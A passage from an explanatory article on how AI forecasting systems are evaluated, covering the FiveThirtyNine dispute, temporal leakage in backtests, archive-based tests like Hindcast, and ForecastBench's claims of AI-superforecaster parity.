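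Suppose two forecasters are equally good and typically differ by 10 percentage points on questions about as hard as these. Over 177 questions, luck alone would produce a gap of around 0.005 between their scores. Related questions make the noise worse. In a September 2024 post about its bot tournament, Metaculus gave the example of 15 questions on which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the strain spreads, many of them resolve Yes together, so they contain less information than 15 unrelated questions. Metaculus expected considerable noise even with the equivalent of 100 independent questions.

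### The re-test on newer questions

Danny Halawi, the first author of the 2024 Berkeley paper, ran FiveThirtyNine's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023, using the same models, prompts and search method. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, according to a reader's summary in the LessWrong comments.

A gap of 0.054 on 324 questions is too large to attribute to luck. It is nearly twice the 0.030 gap between the 2024 Berkeley system and its crowd, although the two gaps come from different questions. The new questions were also harder, since the crowd scored 0.141 on them and 0.095 on the original 177. One commenter found the result so bad that they wanted someone else to repeat the experiment before trusting it. This was reasonable, because Halawi had built a competing system and had published the re-test only in a social media thread.

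Halawi suspected that GPT-4o knew some of the answers from training. The test relied on the model's stated cut-off of October 2023, but Halawi found that the model knew Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened in late October 2023 and was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. This is consistent with an October cut-off, but it shows that a test starting in that month can include questions whose answers the model saw in training.

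Others found signs that the model knew about events after its stated cut-off. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that it seemed aware of an earthquake in November 2023. Paleka and colleagues told the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that its cut-off was in November, and it gave the date of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping on November 15, 2023. They caution that the model might have guessed the date, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October. They recommend leaving a few months between a model's stated cut-off and the first test question. The questions Hsieh and colleagues used had such a gap, and so did most of those in Halawi's re-test if they were spread over the months that followed.

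Halawi's re-test used the same search code, so any leak through the search engine should have helped the bot on the new questions too. The drop therefore suggests that GPT-4o had learned answers in training, or that the original 177 questions happened to suit the bot. A search leak could still have been an additional problem.

### The argument over the search filter

FiveThirtyNine's developers wrote in their paper that they had used the search engine's date limit to keep the answers out. A LessWrong commenter tested this on an example from the paper, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. With Google limited to pages from before October 1, 2023, the top result for "Israel attack on Iran" was an article that Google dated August 11, 2022, but its text included updates from April 19, 2024. The commenter read FiveThirtyNine's code and concluded that it checked only each page's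 publication date, so it would have let this article through.

A Manifold user called AdamK, apparently the co-author Adam Khoja, replied there that the code did more than check publication dates. The LessWrong commenter went back to the code and found that it also checked for tags that record when a page was last updated. The commenter added a correction to the original criticism but doubted that such tags were reliable, and still offered to bet that the bot would do worse than advertised on future questions. The bot's developers had not shown that the filter caught most of the updated articles.

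Paleka and colleagues describe the filter as a simple heuristic that discards articles containing obvious information from after the forecast date. They point out that a less obvious problem would remain even if the filter caught every such article. Suppose a newspaper reported in early April that an attack was certain, then updated the same page to say it had not happened. A human forecaster in early April would have read the first version and might have been misled. The filter removes the page, so the bot avoids the mistake and looks more skilful than it is.

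FutureSearch withdrew one criticism on September 12, 2024, agreeing that it had misread a sentence. The bot's developers had written that they sampled five forecasts per question and averaged the results. FutureSearch took this to mean that they had compared the bot with five randomly chosen people on Metaculus instead of the full crowd, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming* had the same concern. The five forecasts more likely came from the bot.

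### Trying the public bot

The Center for AI Safety made FiveThirtyNine free to use, and people soon posted strange answers from it. Asked for the probability that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, the bot gave 35%, 30% and 30%. The probability can't fall as the deadline moves later, because a weapon that exists before 2030 also exists before 2040. The bot also gave a 15% chance that two California teams would meet in the 2025 NBA finals. That matchup is impossible because all the California teams play in the Western Conference, and the finals are between the winners of the Western and Eastern Conferences.

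Astral Codex Ten asked the bot about Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras. The bot gave a 35% chance that the city's population would reach 1,000 in 2027 and the same chance that it would reach 100,000 in 2028. It had collected many articles about the city's prospects but had not found its current population or growth rate. Hsieh and colleagues' agent had made much the same mistake with the price of Ethereum.

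A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether the articles FiveThirtyNine retrieved affected its forecasts at all. FiveThirtyNine gave an 85% chance that China would land on the Moon before 2050, and ChatGPT gave the same answer with a two-sentence prompt and no articles. Current news adds little to a forecast about 2050, however, so this match does not show that the articles were useless on questions about the coming weeks.

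The bot had different problems with short-term questions. A forum author compared its forecasts with the platforms' in mid-September 2024, about two weeks before former president Jimmy Carter's 100th birthday. The bot gave Carter a 35% chance of reaching 100, while Manifold's price was 95%. Carter did turn 100. The bot also gave a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube before October 1, compared with the Metaculus crowd's 2%.

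Phan and colleagues had already disclosed several of these weaknesses. They wrote that the bot did poorly on recent events and on questions about to resolve, that its probabilities were not always consistent, and that it answered invalid questions instead of rejecting them. People who test a bot by hand also tend to post its worst answers, so the examples do not measure its average accuracy. Halawi's re-test is better evidence of that. Astral Codex Ten was unconvinced by the claim but still called the bot a big advance for being the first high-quality AI forecaster that the public could use for free.

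The bot's authors replied about the word "superhuman" and the code that checked for updated pages, but they did not settle whether the crowd's forecasts should also have been rescaled, or why the bot did so much worse on Halawi's questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* still cites both problems as reasons to distrust the result. Soon after the announcement, a Metaculus team member commented on LessWrong, inviting Dan Hendrycks, one of the bot's authors, to enter it in the platform's live tournament and offering to pay for its use of commercial models. This offered a way to resolve the dispute, because the tournament's questions were still open and neither GPT-4o's training data nor an updated web page could have contained the answers.

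## How answers leak into tests on past questions

The dispute over FiveThirtyNine raised suspicions that GPT-4o had learned some answers in training and that the search engine had returned pages edited after the events. Both are forms of temporal leakage, which can affect any backtest. A 2025 paper by Paleka and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, listed these and several other ways a backtest can overstate a forecaster's skill. Other researchers have since measured some of these effects, making it possible to judge how much they matter for the 2024 Berkeley result.

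### Questions that give away their own answers

Paleka and colleagues describe a problem they call logical leakage, in which the fact that a question can already be scored reveals its answer. They imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise nobody in 2035 could know it. The revealed answer can also be no. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died.

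The 2024 Berkeley test set included some questions whose answers could be inferred from the fact that they had already resolved. Its questions all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but Halawi and colleagues did not remove those with much later deadlines. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only as Yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the dataset, or about 35 of the 914 test questions. In PROPHET, another forecasting dataset, the share was at least 10%.

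If the system had answered all 35 affected questions perfectly, scoring 0 on each, its overall score of 0.179 would come entirely from the other 96.2% of the questions, where its average would be 0.179 / 0.962, or about 0.186. If the crowd scored its usual 0.149 on those questions, the gap would widen from 0.030 to 0.037. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because nobody has published the system's scores on the affected questions.

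The system probably did much worse than that on these questions. To exploit the flaw, a model has to know that the person asking already has the answer, but the Berkeley prompts gave the simulated forecast date as today's date. The fine-tuned model could still have learned the pattern from its training questions. They had all resolved before June 2023, so those with distant deadlines had mostly resolved early too, usually as Yes. But its training targets were never more than 7.5 percentage points from the crowd forecast, which limits how much of the pattern it could have learned.

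A forecaster who doesn't notice the pattern gets a worse score. Suppose a crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 10% chance of happening before 2036. One happens within months and enters the test set, while the other nine questions stay out because they are still open. The crowd scores a poor 0.81 on the one question that counts. The 35 questions may therefore have made both the system and the crowd look worse.

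Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. Under this rule, a test run in January 2024 would drop the Sudan question. The rule leaves fewer questions and favors short-term ones, but it is simple to apply because platforms record each question's closing date.

The problem is worse for questions that researchers write from news reports after the event. News mostly covers things that happened, often in odd detail. One dataset built this way includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the question itself suggests the answer is Yes. The method also misses questions that people would have asked. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it,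 and a program that generates questions from their articles is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue later that year.

To measure how much a question's wording reveals its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on forecasting questions without giving it any news. It was right on more than 80% of the yes/no questions in the Detroit dataset, where guessing would have scored 50%, but on only 55% of questions from Metaculus and 59% from Manifold. Those two platforms supplied more than 60% of the Berkeley test questions, so the wording of most of them probably revealed little about the answers.

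### Pages that change after their date

A backtest with news search depends on keeping out later pages, but Paleka and colleagues found that some got past date filters. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. The search still returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned the prize.

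Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page is old. A search engine limited to pages from 2019 still uses today's ranking system, which may favor pages that later events made interesting. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College ranked highly, although the date had no special link with US politics until the Capitol riot of 2021. A model that saw this result would get a hint that no one had in 2019. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often ranking changes a forecast.

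In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They ran these on Google, limited to pages from before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then compared each page with the known answer and rated any later information on a scale from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (reveals the answer), with 3 meaning a major clue. The researchers checked 134 of the ratings by hand and found that the model was fairly reliable at spotting pages that revealed the answer.

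About a third of the 38,879 pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue or the answer, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo, another search engine, were 81% and 55%.

The pages leaked answers in several ways. One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile-tracking page, first published in 2017, that its owners had kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but the website showed a link next to it to a story about a launch in December 2023. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update. One gave 2020, so a program that checks page dates would have let it through, but it mentioned that Finland had joined NATO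 in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by leaving something out. For example, a 2025 timeline of conflicts between the United States and Iran that lists no war by 2024 reveals that there wasn't one.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much this helps a forecaster. They again used gpt-oss-120b and gave it 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after its training data ended, along with different sets of the pages Google had returned.

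| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that revealed the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

A handful of leaking pages improved the score by 0.134, more than four times the gap between the 2024 Berkeley system and the crowd. But the researchers had chosen the 93 questions because Google had returned a page revealing the answer to each, so 0.134 is the gain on questions with a leak. If 41% of a test set had the same gain and the rest had no leaks, the average would improve by about 0.055. A real system would probably gain less, since it would read the leaking pages mixed with dozens of clean ones. However, a system that ranks articles by relevance to the question, as the Berkeley system does, would tend to put a page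 with the answer near the top.

### The news services Berkeley used

El Lahib and colleagues audited general web search, but the 2024 Berkeley system searched Google News and NewsCatcher, and nobody has published a similar audit of those services. The audit applies more directly to FiveThirtyNine and the agent that Hsieh and colleagues built, which both relied on date-limited web search.

The Berkeley system faced some of the same risks. It used each service's default ranking, which could reflect later events. Halawi and colleagues report that their program for downloading web pages sometimes hit a paywall or an error message, so it evidently fetched at least some articles from the live web after the questions had resolved. An article published in July and edited in September would have kept its July date.

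Other features of the Berkeley test made leaks less likely. It used news articles, most of which change less after publication than the trackers and timelines that El Lahib and colleagues found. Halawi and colleagues also ran their test within about eight months of the earliest forecast dates, so their pages had far less time to change than the oldest ones in the Google audit. In that audit, 46% of the pages retrieved for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

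The system's forecasts also suggest that it rarely saw the answer. When gpt-oss-120b read pages with strong leaks, its median score was 0.014, equivalent to a forecast about 12 percentage points from the truth. The Berkeley system was seldom that confident, and it fell furthest behind the crowd close to the deadline. For the question about Kevin McCarthy's resignation, the articles it retrieved for November 30 reported only that there had been no announcement yet. Leaks could still have moved some of its forecasts slightly toward the right answer, and only a new audit of the retrieved articles could measure that.

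Clean pages did not help gpt-oss-120b, whereas news improved the Berkeley system's score by 0.020. But El Lahib and colleagues cut off the news on the day each question opened, while the Berkeley system could read everything published between the opening and the forecast date, which is when most of the useful news about a question comes out. Because of this difference, the two results don't show that Berkeley's gain came from leaks.

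### Filtering out later information

Since date limits are not enough, some newer tests have a second model read the search results and remove any that contain later information. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combined this with two other controls. It used a question only if the tested model's knowledge cutoff came before the forecast date, and its program set the date limit on every search so that the tested model couldn't change it. The filtering model was given each result and the date limit, but not the question or its answer. In an audit, 1.37% of the results that passed the filter still contained later information.

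That is a low rate per result, but a model could read up to 20 results on each question. If leaks were spread at random, about 24% of questions with 20 results would have at least one. Leaks probably cluster on the same questions, so the true share should be lower, and a leaking result need not reveal the answer. Ma and colleagues also compared earlier tests, and judged that the 2024 Berkeley test partly controlled for knowledge cut-offs but had no content filter.

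Filters also remove good evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports an audit of 2,272 search results, in which one language model checked the filtering decisions of another. The filter caught 320 of 341 leaks (94%) but also threw out 577 of 1,931 clean results (30%). Losing clean results might make a system look worse in testing than in live use, where it could read everything, while missed leaks could make it look better. Neither audit measured the net effect on forecasts.

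### What the model already knows

A model can also learn outcomes in training. Halawi and colleagues found no sign of this when they probed their models with 20 events from mid-2023, but the probe could have missed leaks. If a model had learned the outcomes of 14% of such events, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 20 were among them. The events were also major news, such as the 2023 Turkish presidential election, while many test questions concerned narrower matters, such as a company's plans or a single sports result. A model may also have learned an outcome even when its answer denies this, as may be the case with GPT-4o and Biden's November 2023 meeting with Xi.

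A model's stated training cut-off is an unreliable guide to what it knows. According to Paleka and colleagues, developers publish these dates to warn users that answers about later events may be wrong, and some dates may cover only the main stage of training. The examples of preferred answers that developers collect afterwards can contain later facts, and so can a chatbot's hidden instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude, whose cut-off was November 2024, reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. A model's release date is a safer limit, because most developers do not change a model's weights after releasing it.

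Release dates are stronger evidence against leakage in the Berkeley result than the probe is. OpenAI released the version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned in June 2023, and the test questions opened on or after June 1. The model could not have learned the outcomes in its original training, except possibly for a few questions that resolved within days, and the fine-tuning used only questions that had resolved earlier. On its own, this model scored 0.182, compared with 0.179 for the full system. The newer GPT-4, which could in principle have learned some of the outcomes before its release in November, scored 0.186. Memorized answers therefore explain little, if any, of the system's performance. However, the newer model wrote the search queries for both models, so some hindsight could have influenced the forecasts through the search results.

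### Telling a model to forget

As models' cut-offs move later, fewer resolved questions remain whose answers they cannot have seen. Some researchers have tried to reuse older questions by telling the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on about 475 Metaculus questions, of which roughly 200 had resolved before every model's cut-off and the rest after all of them.

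The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The human crowd scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were hardly any more difficult. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023 closed 48% of the gap. This worked best on business questions (91%) and worst on politics and geopolitics (33%), perhaps because models are trained on much more text about elections and wars.

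Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Among models trained specifically for reasoning, 98.8% of explanations mentioned nothing after the cutoff, yet when instructed to ignore later knowledge, these models still had a larger gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067. One model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, citing how rarely such ceasefires happen. The reasoning was sensible and the forecast was right, so a reader could not tell whether the model had worked out the answer or recalled it. This is another reason to doubt tests that rely on a model's account of what it knows.

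Berkeley tested its 2024 models on questions from after their cut-offs, so these results do not show that those models had learned the answers. The results do rule out prompting as a simple remedy for leaks. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* raises similar doubts about prompting and recommends models whose training data contains only text from before the period under study. But such a model must be older than every test question, so it is a poor substitute for the current model that researchers want to test.

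### Measuring how much memory helps

Researchers often check for memorized answers by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can give false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, which the models could not have memorized. Relative to the crowd, four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061, probably because a model's general knowledge goes out of date after its cut-off.

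They also worked out how much a partial leak is worth. Suppose a model would honestly forecast *h*, the outcome is *o* (1 or 0), and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome:

f = (1 − w)h + wo

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the error is multiplied by (1 − w) and the Brier score by (1 − w)². If the forecast without the leak is 40% and the event happens, the score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 70% and cuts the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. A vague memory of the outcome can therefore distort a backtest a good deal. The score improves most on questions with surprising outcomes, since a model that would have forecast 95% for an event that happened has little to gain.

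Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cut-off, since general knowledge fades gradually while memorized answers stop at once. The other compares the model with a second model that could not have seen the answers but whose knowledge goes out of date in a similar way. Both checks found the leaks in models that Zhang and Stadie had deliberately taught some answers. Among leading commercial models, the checks found one case that looked like leakage. Five others had looked suspicious on the simple comparison, but they showed no significant leakage at the cut-offs tested.

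Li and colleagues, by contrast, found large jumps of about 0.13 and 0.17 at the cut-offs of two models. They compared whole quarters, however, so some of the difference could come from the models' knowledge going out of date. They also compared the two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. A gap that large is hard to explain by general knowledge alone, because the models did about equally well on questions that neither had seen. The size of the leak evidently varies with the model and the questions, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

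### Copied forecasts

Most backtests use questions from public platforms, where the crowd's forecasts are also public. A model may encounter those forecasts in its training data or search results. For example, Manifold users began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many explained their reasoning. A model that copies the market's price will match the crowd without any forecasting ability.

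Finding a market's price from the forecast date differs from finding a leaked answer, because a person forecasting on that date could have looked up the same price. It still matters when researchers claim that a system matches the crowd, since the system may have copied the crowd's forecast. The 2024 Berkeley system did not simply copy the crowd, as its forecasts typically differed from the crowd's by about 24 percentage points. It searched news services rather than the open web, but news stories sometimes quote betting odds, so a little of the crowd's opinion could have reached it that way. More came through fine-tuning, which used crowd forecasts on earlier questions.

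Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. The relevant Berkeley result is then the average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts, which beat the crowd by 0.003. Copying the crowd's forecast also matters in tests on open questions, such as ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters.

### Linked outcomes

Questions from the same few months often depend on the same events, so a forecaster who guesses one big event correctly can look skilled on dozens of questions. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. Every event in a set has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. An honest forecaster who cannot see the coin gives every event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who gambles on heads and gives every event 67% can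 expect a score of 0.22 if the guess is right and 0.33 if it is wrong.

The gambler is worse on average, at 0.28, but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If researchers test many systems on one set of questions, the winner may well be a gambler who got lucky. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to gambling this way, choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each forecast. It is less clear that language models do this, since their forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent.

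The Berkeley test compared one main system with the crowd, so its result did not come from picking the luckiest of many systems. But all its questions resolved within about eight months, and the gap between the system and the crowd might have been different in another period. Repeating the test over several periods would address this. Each period needs its own forecast date as well as its own questions, because otherwise the same election or war could still decide many of the answers in all of them.

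### Frozen archives and replayed markets

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing these problems would lower any published score. They argue that the scores are hard to trust because systems could have benefited from the flaws, but they note that some flaws might not change how the systems rank. El Lahib and colleagues showed that leaked pages can inflate a score, but they did not re-run any published system. Halawi's re-test of FiveThirtyNine comes closest to a direct demonstration. The bot did much worse on newer questions, but the re-test changed the questions as well as the chance of leakage, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

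One way to settle such doubts is to save the news before the events happen and let every system search only the saved copy. Autocast's archive of dated news did this in part. FutureSearch later built a benchmark from web pages it had saved before its questions resolved. But live Google searches still determined the order in which a system saw those pages, and El Lahib and colleagues point out that this ranking could reflect later events.

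*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Unlike a web page, an archived post does not change when its author later edits or deletes the original. In every search, the database excludes posts created after the forecast date, and a model cannot bypass this filter. The researchers tested models on 216 settled Polymarket questions, setting each forecast date to the day before the market closed or the last day of the archive, whichever came first.

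Nine freely available models forecast each question with and without the archive. All nine were older than the test period, so they could not have memorized the answers. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, and the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179. So retrieval can help even without leaks, which supports the Berkeley finding that news was the most valuable part of the system.

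Retrieval corrected more forecasts than it spoiled on sports and awards, where Reddit users had discussed concrete facts, but it made forecasts worse on entertainment. Most entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would be number one on the Billboard chart, and the answer was usually No. Models tended to predict No without the archive, but when they were given posts by excited fans, they treated the excitement as evidence.

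Hindcast is better at preventing leaks through search than leaks through a model's training data. A model released in late 2026 could have learned the outcomes of all 216 markets in training. Ye and colleagues plan to add new markets as models advance, but their archive ends on January 31, 2026, so they would have to extend it or ask models to forecast from increasingly old news.

The choice of markets also favored retrieval. The researchers had a language model search the archive for posts supporting each side of a question, and kept only markets where posts from before the market closed strongly supported the side that turned out to be right. Using the answer to choose the questions is close to logical leakage. The gain from retrieval would probably be smaller on a random set of markets, some with misleading posts. Choosing markets by how much people had posted about them, whichever side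 the posts favored, would avoid the problem.

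## Tests on questions whose answers were not yet known

Live tests avoid the leaks that affect backtests. No model can have learned an answer in training if the answer does not exist yet, as Epoch AI, a research group, notes of one such test. Search engines also cannot return pages edited after the event, and nobody can choose the questions based on the results. Two organisations have run large live tests since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, maintains a ranking of AI forecasters called ForecastBench. Metaculus holds tournaments in which bots and paid professionals answer the same questions. People led both in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 neither test showed a reliable difference between the best AI systems and the best people.

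### ForecastBench

Karger and six co-authors introduced ForecastBench in a 2024 paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Three of the co-authors, Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han, had built the 2024 Berkeley system.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and INFER, which is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with public data, such as records of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. An example is whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today. A forecaster gives one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question.

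The Forecasting Research Institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill. Many concern one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do quickly.

The program fixes each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due. It also records the current price or crowd forecast for every market question. Forecasters normally see this number next to the question, and much of the later argument about ForecastBench concerns it.

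On July 21, 2024, 39 superforecasters gave forecasts on 200 questions drawn at random from the benchmark. Members of the public and a range of language models answered the same questions. The superforecasters were more accurate than the best model (p < 0.001), even though the leading models were all given the crowd forecast for the market questions. The best model without the crowd forecast was less accurate than the leading models.

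### Comparing people from 2024 with models from 2026

The superforecasters' only scored forecasts date from that one day, while newer models answer newer questions, which may be harder or easier. The institute therefore subtracts a measure of difficulty from each score. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scored 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05, and a negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market.

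Since March 2026 the institute has presented the results as a Brier Index, which runs the other way, so that higher is better. If *a* is a forecaster's average adjusted score and *C* is the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, the index is

100 × (1 − √(a + C)).

Adding *C* puts the score back on the ordinary Brier scale. A perfect forecaster then scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores about 50. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to a list of events that all happened and 31.1% to a list of events that did not happen.

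On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. With *C* at 0.0769, their index on market questions was 75.6. In April it had been 80.3, although none of their forecasts had changed. Harder questions had entered the pool and raised *C* by about 37%, which lowered everyone's index. Index scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters listed on the same date.

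| Date | Questions and measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All, adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| April 2026 | Market, Brier Index (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Market, Brier Index | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Autumn 2026 | All, Brier Index | 68.9 | 68.8 |

The October 2025 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, where the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The last row comes from Harford, who adds that an ordinary member of the public averages 62.8 and a language model with no special tuning averages a little over 61.

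AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. At the end of June a system from Cassi AI passed them on market questions, and on July 16 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. Its test estimated how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

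A high p-value does not prove equality, so the figures for xAI and Google DeepMind would also fit a modest superforecaster lead that the test was too small to detect. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead. The case for Cassi is stronger than for the others.

### What Cassi's system does

According to the institute, Cassi's program generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Between January and July 2026, the company refined how the program gathers and organises information but kept the overall design largely the same.

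By early 2024, Halawi and colleagues' Berkeley system already wrote sub-questions, searched the news, discarded irrelevant articles and combined several forecasts, as Cassi does. The two systems differ most in the last step. Halawi and colleagues rejected a joint forecast written by GPT-4 and used a weighted mean, while Cassi has a model combine the forecasts. Newer models may be better at weighing other models' arguments, but it is impossible to tell from a leaderboard score how much that step contributes. Cassi also uses an ensemble of different models, whereas the six Berkeley forecasts all came from versions of GPT-4. The institute's description of Cassi doesn't mention fine-tuning, which was the Berkeley paper's main technical contribution.

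### Superforecasters who forecast only once

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied to the parity announcement within about a week. It stands to lose business if AI systems are as good as its forecasters, but its main complaint is hard to dispute. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objected that the institute compared continually improving systems with forecasts people made in July 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and made few updates, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The Good Judgment Project's experiments had found that teams beat individuals, so matching the median of 39 people working separately is a lower standard than matching a good team.

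A reader of the institute's October 2025 post had made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of many forecasters favours the people. That was a fair point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which pools several models.

Good Judgment also criticized the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment considers these effectively dataset questions, since anyone could approach them using sports databases and climate records, and says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and problems with little data. This limits what ForecastBench can show about the hardest kinds of forecasting, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the superforecasters answered questions from the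 same kinds of source.

The institute had itself warned in its announcement that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of one probability. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering the additional human forecasts. Good Judgment expects the comparison to become less reliable again after another one-off round, and would prefer a continuous public contest on topics that decision-makers nominate.

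### Whether the difficulty adjustment is fair

Superforecasters answered 57 of the scored market questions, all from one round, while AI systems have answered up to 3,076 from 33 rounds. If the adjustment favors some kinds of question, the apparent parity could be false. In the institute's simulations, where the true ranking of forecasters was known, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

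*The copier line*, an analysis that a forum user called Dominus published in August 2026, checked the adjustment on 423,396 real forecasts and found a bias. Forecasters gain most relative to the market when its price is near 50%, and least when the price is close to 0 or 100%, as it is for half of the market questions. Someone who happened to receive more questions priced near 50% would therefore look more skilful than they were.

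The superforecasters gained nothing from this. They had more questions in the middle of the range and fewer near-certain ones than the AI systems, but the effects nearly cancelled. Reweighting their questions to match the whole pool moved their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a negligible change. The check covers only market questions, because dataset questions, which make up half of the overall score, have no market price to compare against.

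### Forecasts that repeat the market's price

Forecasters see the recorded price, so a model can do respectably by repeating it. The institute had reported in an earlier post that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention this, and that nobody had explored whether the leading systems forecast independently or only repackage market prices.

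Dominus calculated how forecasters would score if they copied the market price. Submitting the price from the due date would give an adjusted score of exactly zero, because that price is also the measure of difficulty. This corresponds to an index of 72.3. But forecasters see a price from ten days earlier, which is a little less accurate, so copying it scores 70.9. On market questions, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, or three-quarters, score no better than that.

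The institute runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without the recorded price. They typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts slightly worse.

In a stricter test, Dominus compared each of 527 forecasters with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Only two came close, Cassi's system (−0.0220, p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (−0.0173, p = 0.017). A few of 527 entries will look good by chance, but these two are somewhat less likely to be flukes because the institute and Good Judgment had singled them out before Dominus ran the test. Most likely, Cassi and the superforecasters both add information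 to the market's price, in roughly equal amounts, and most other entries add none.

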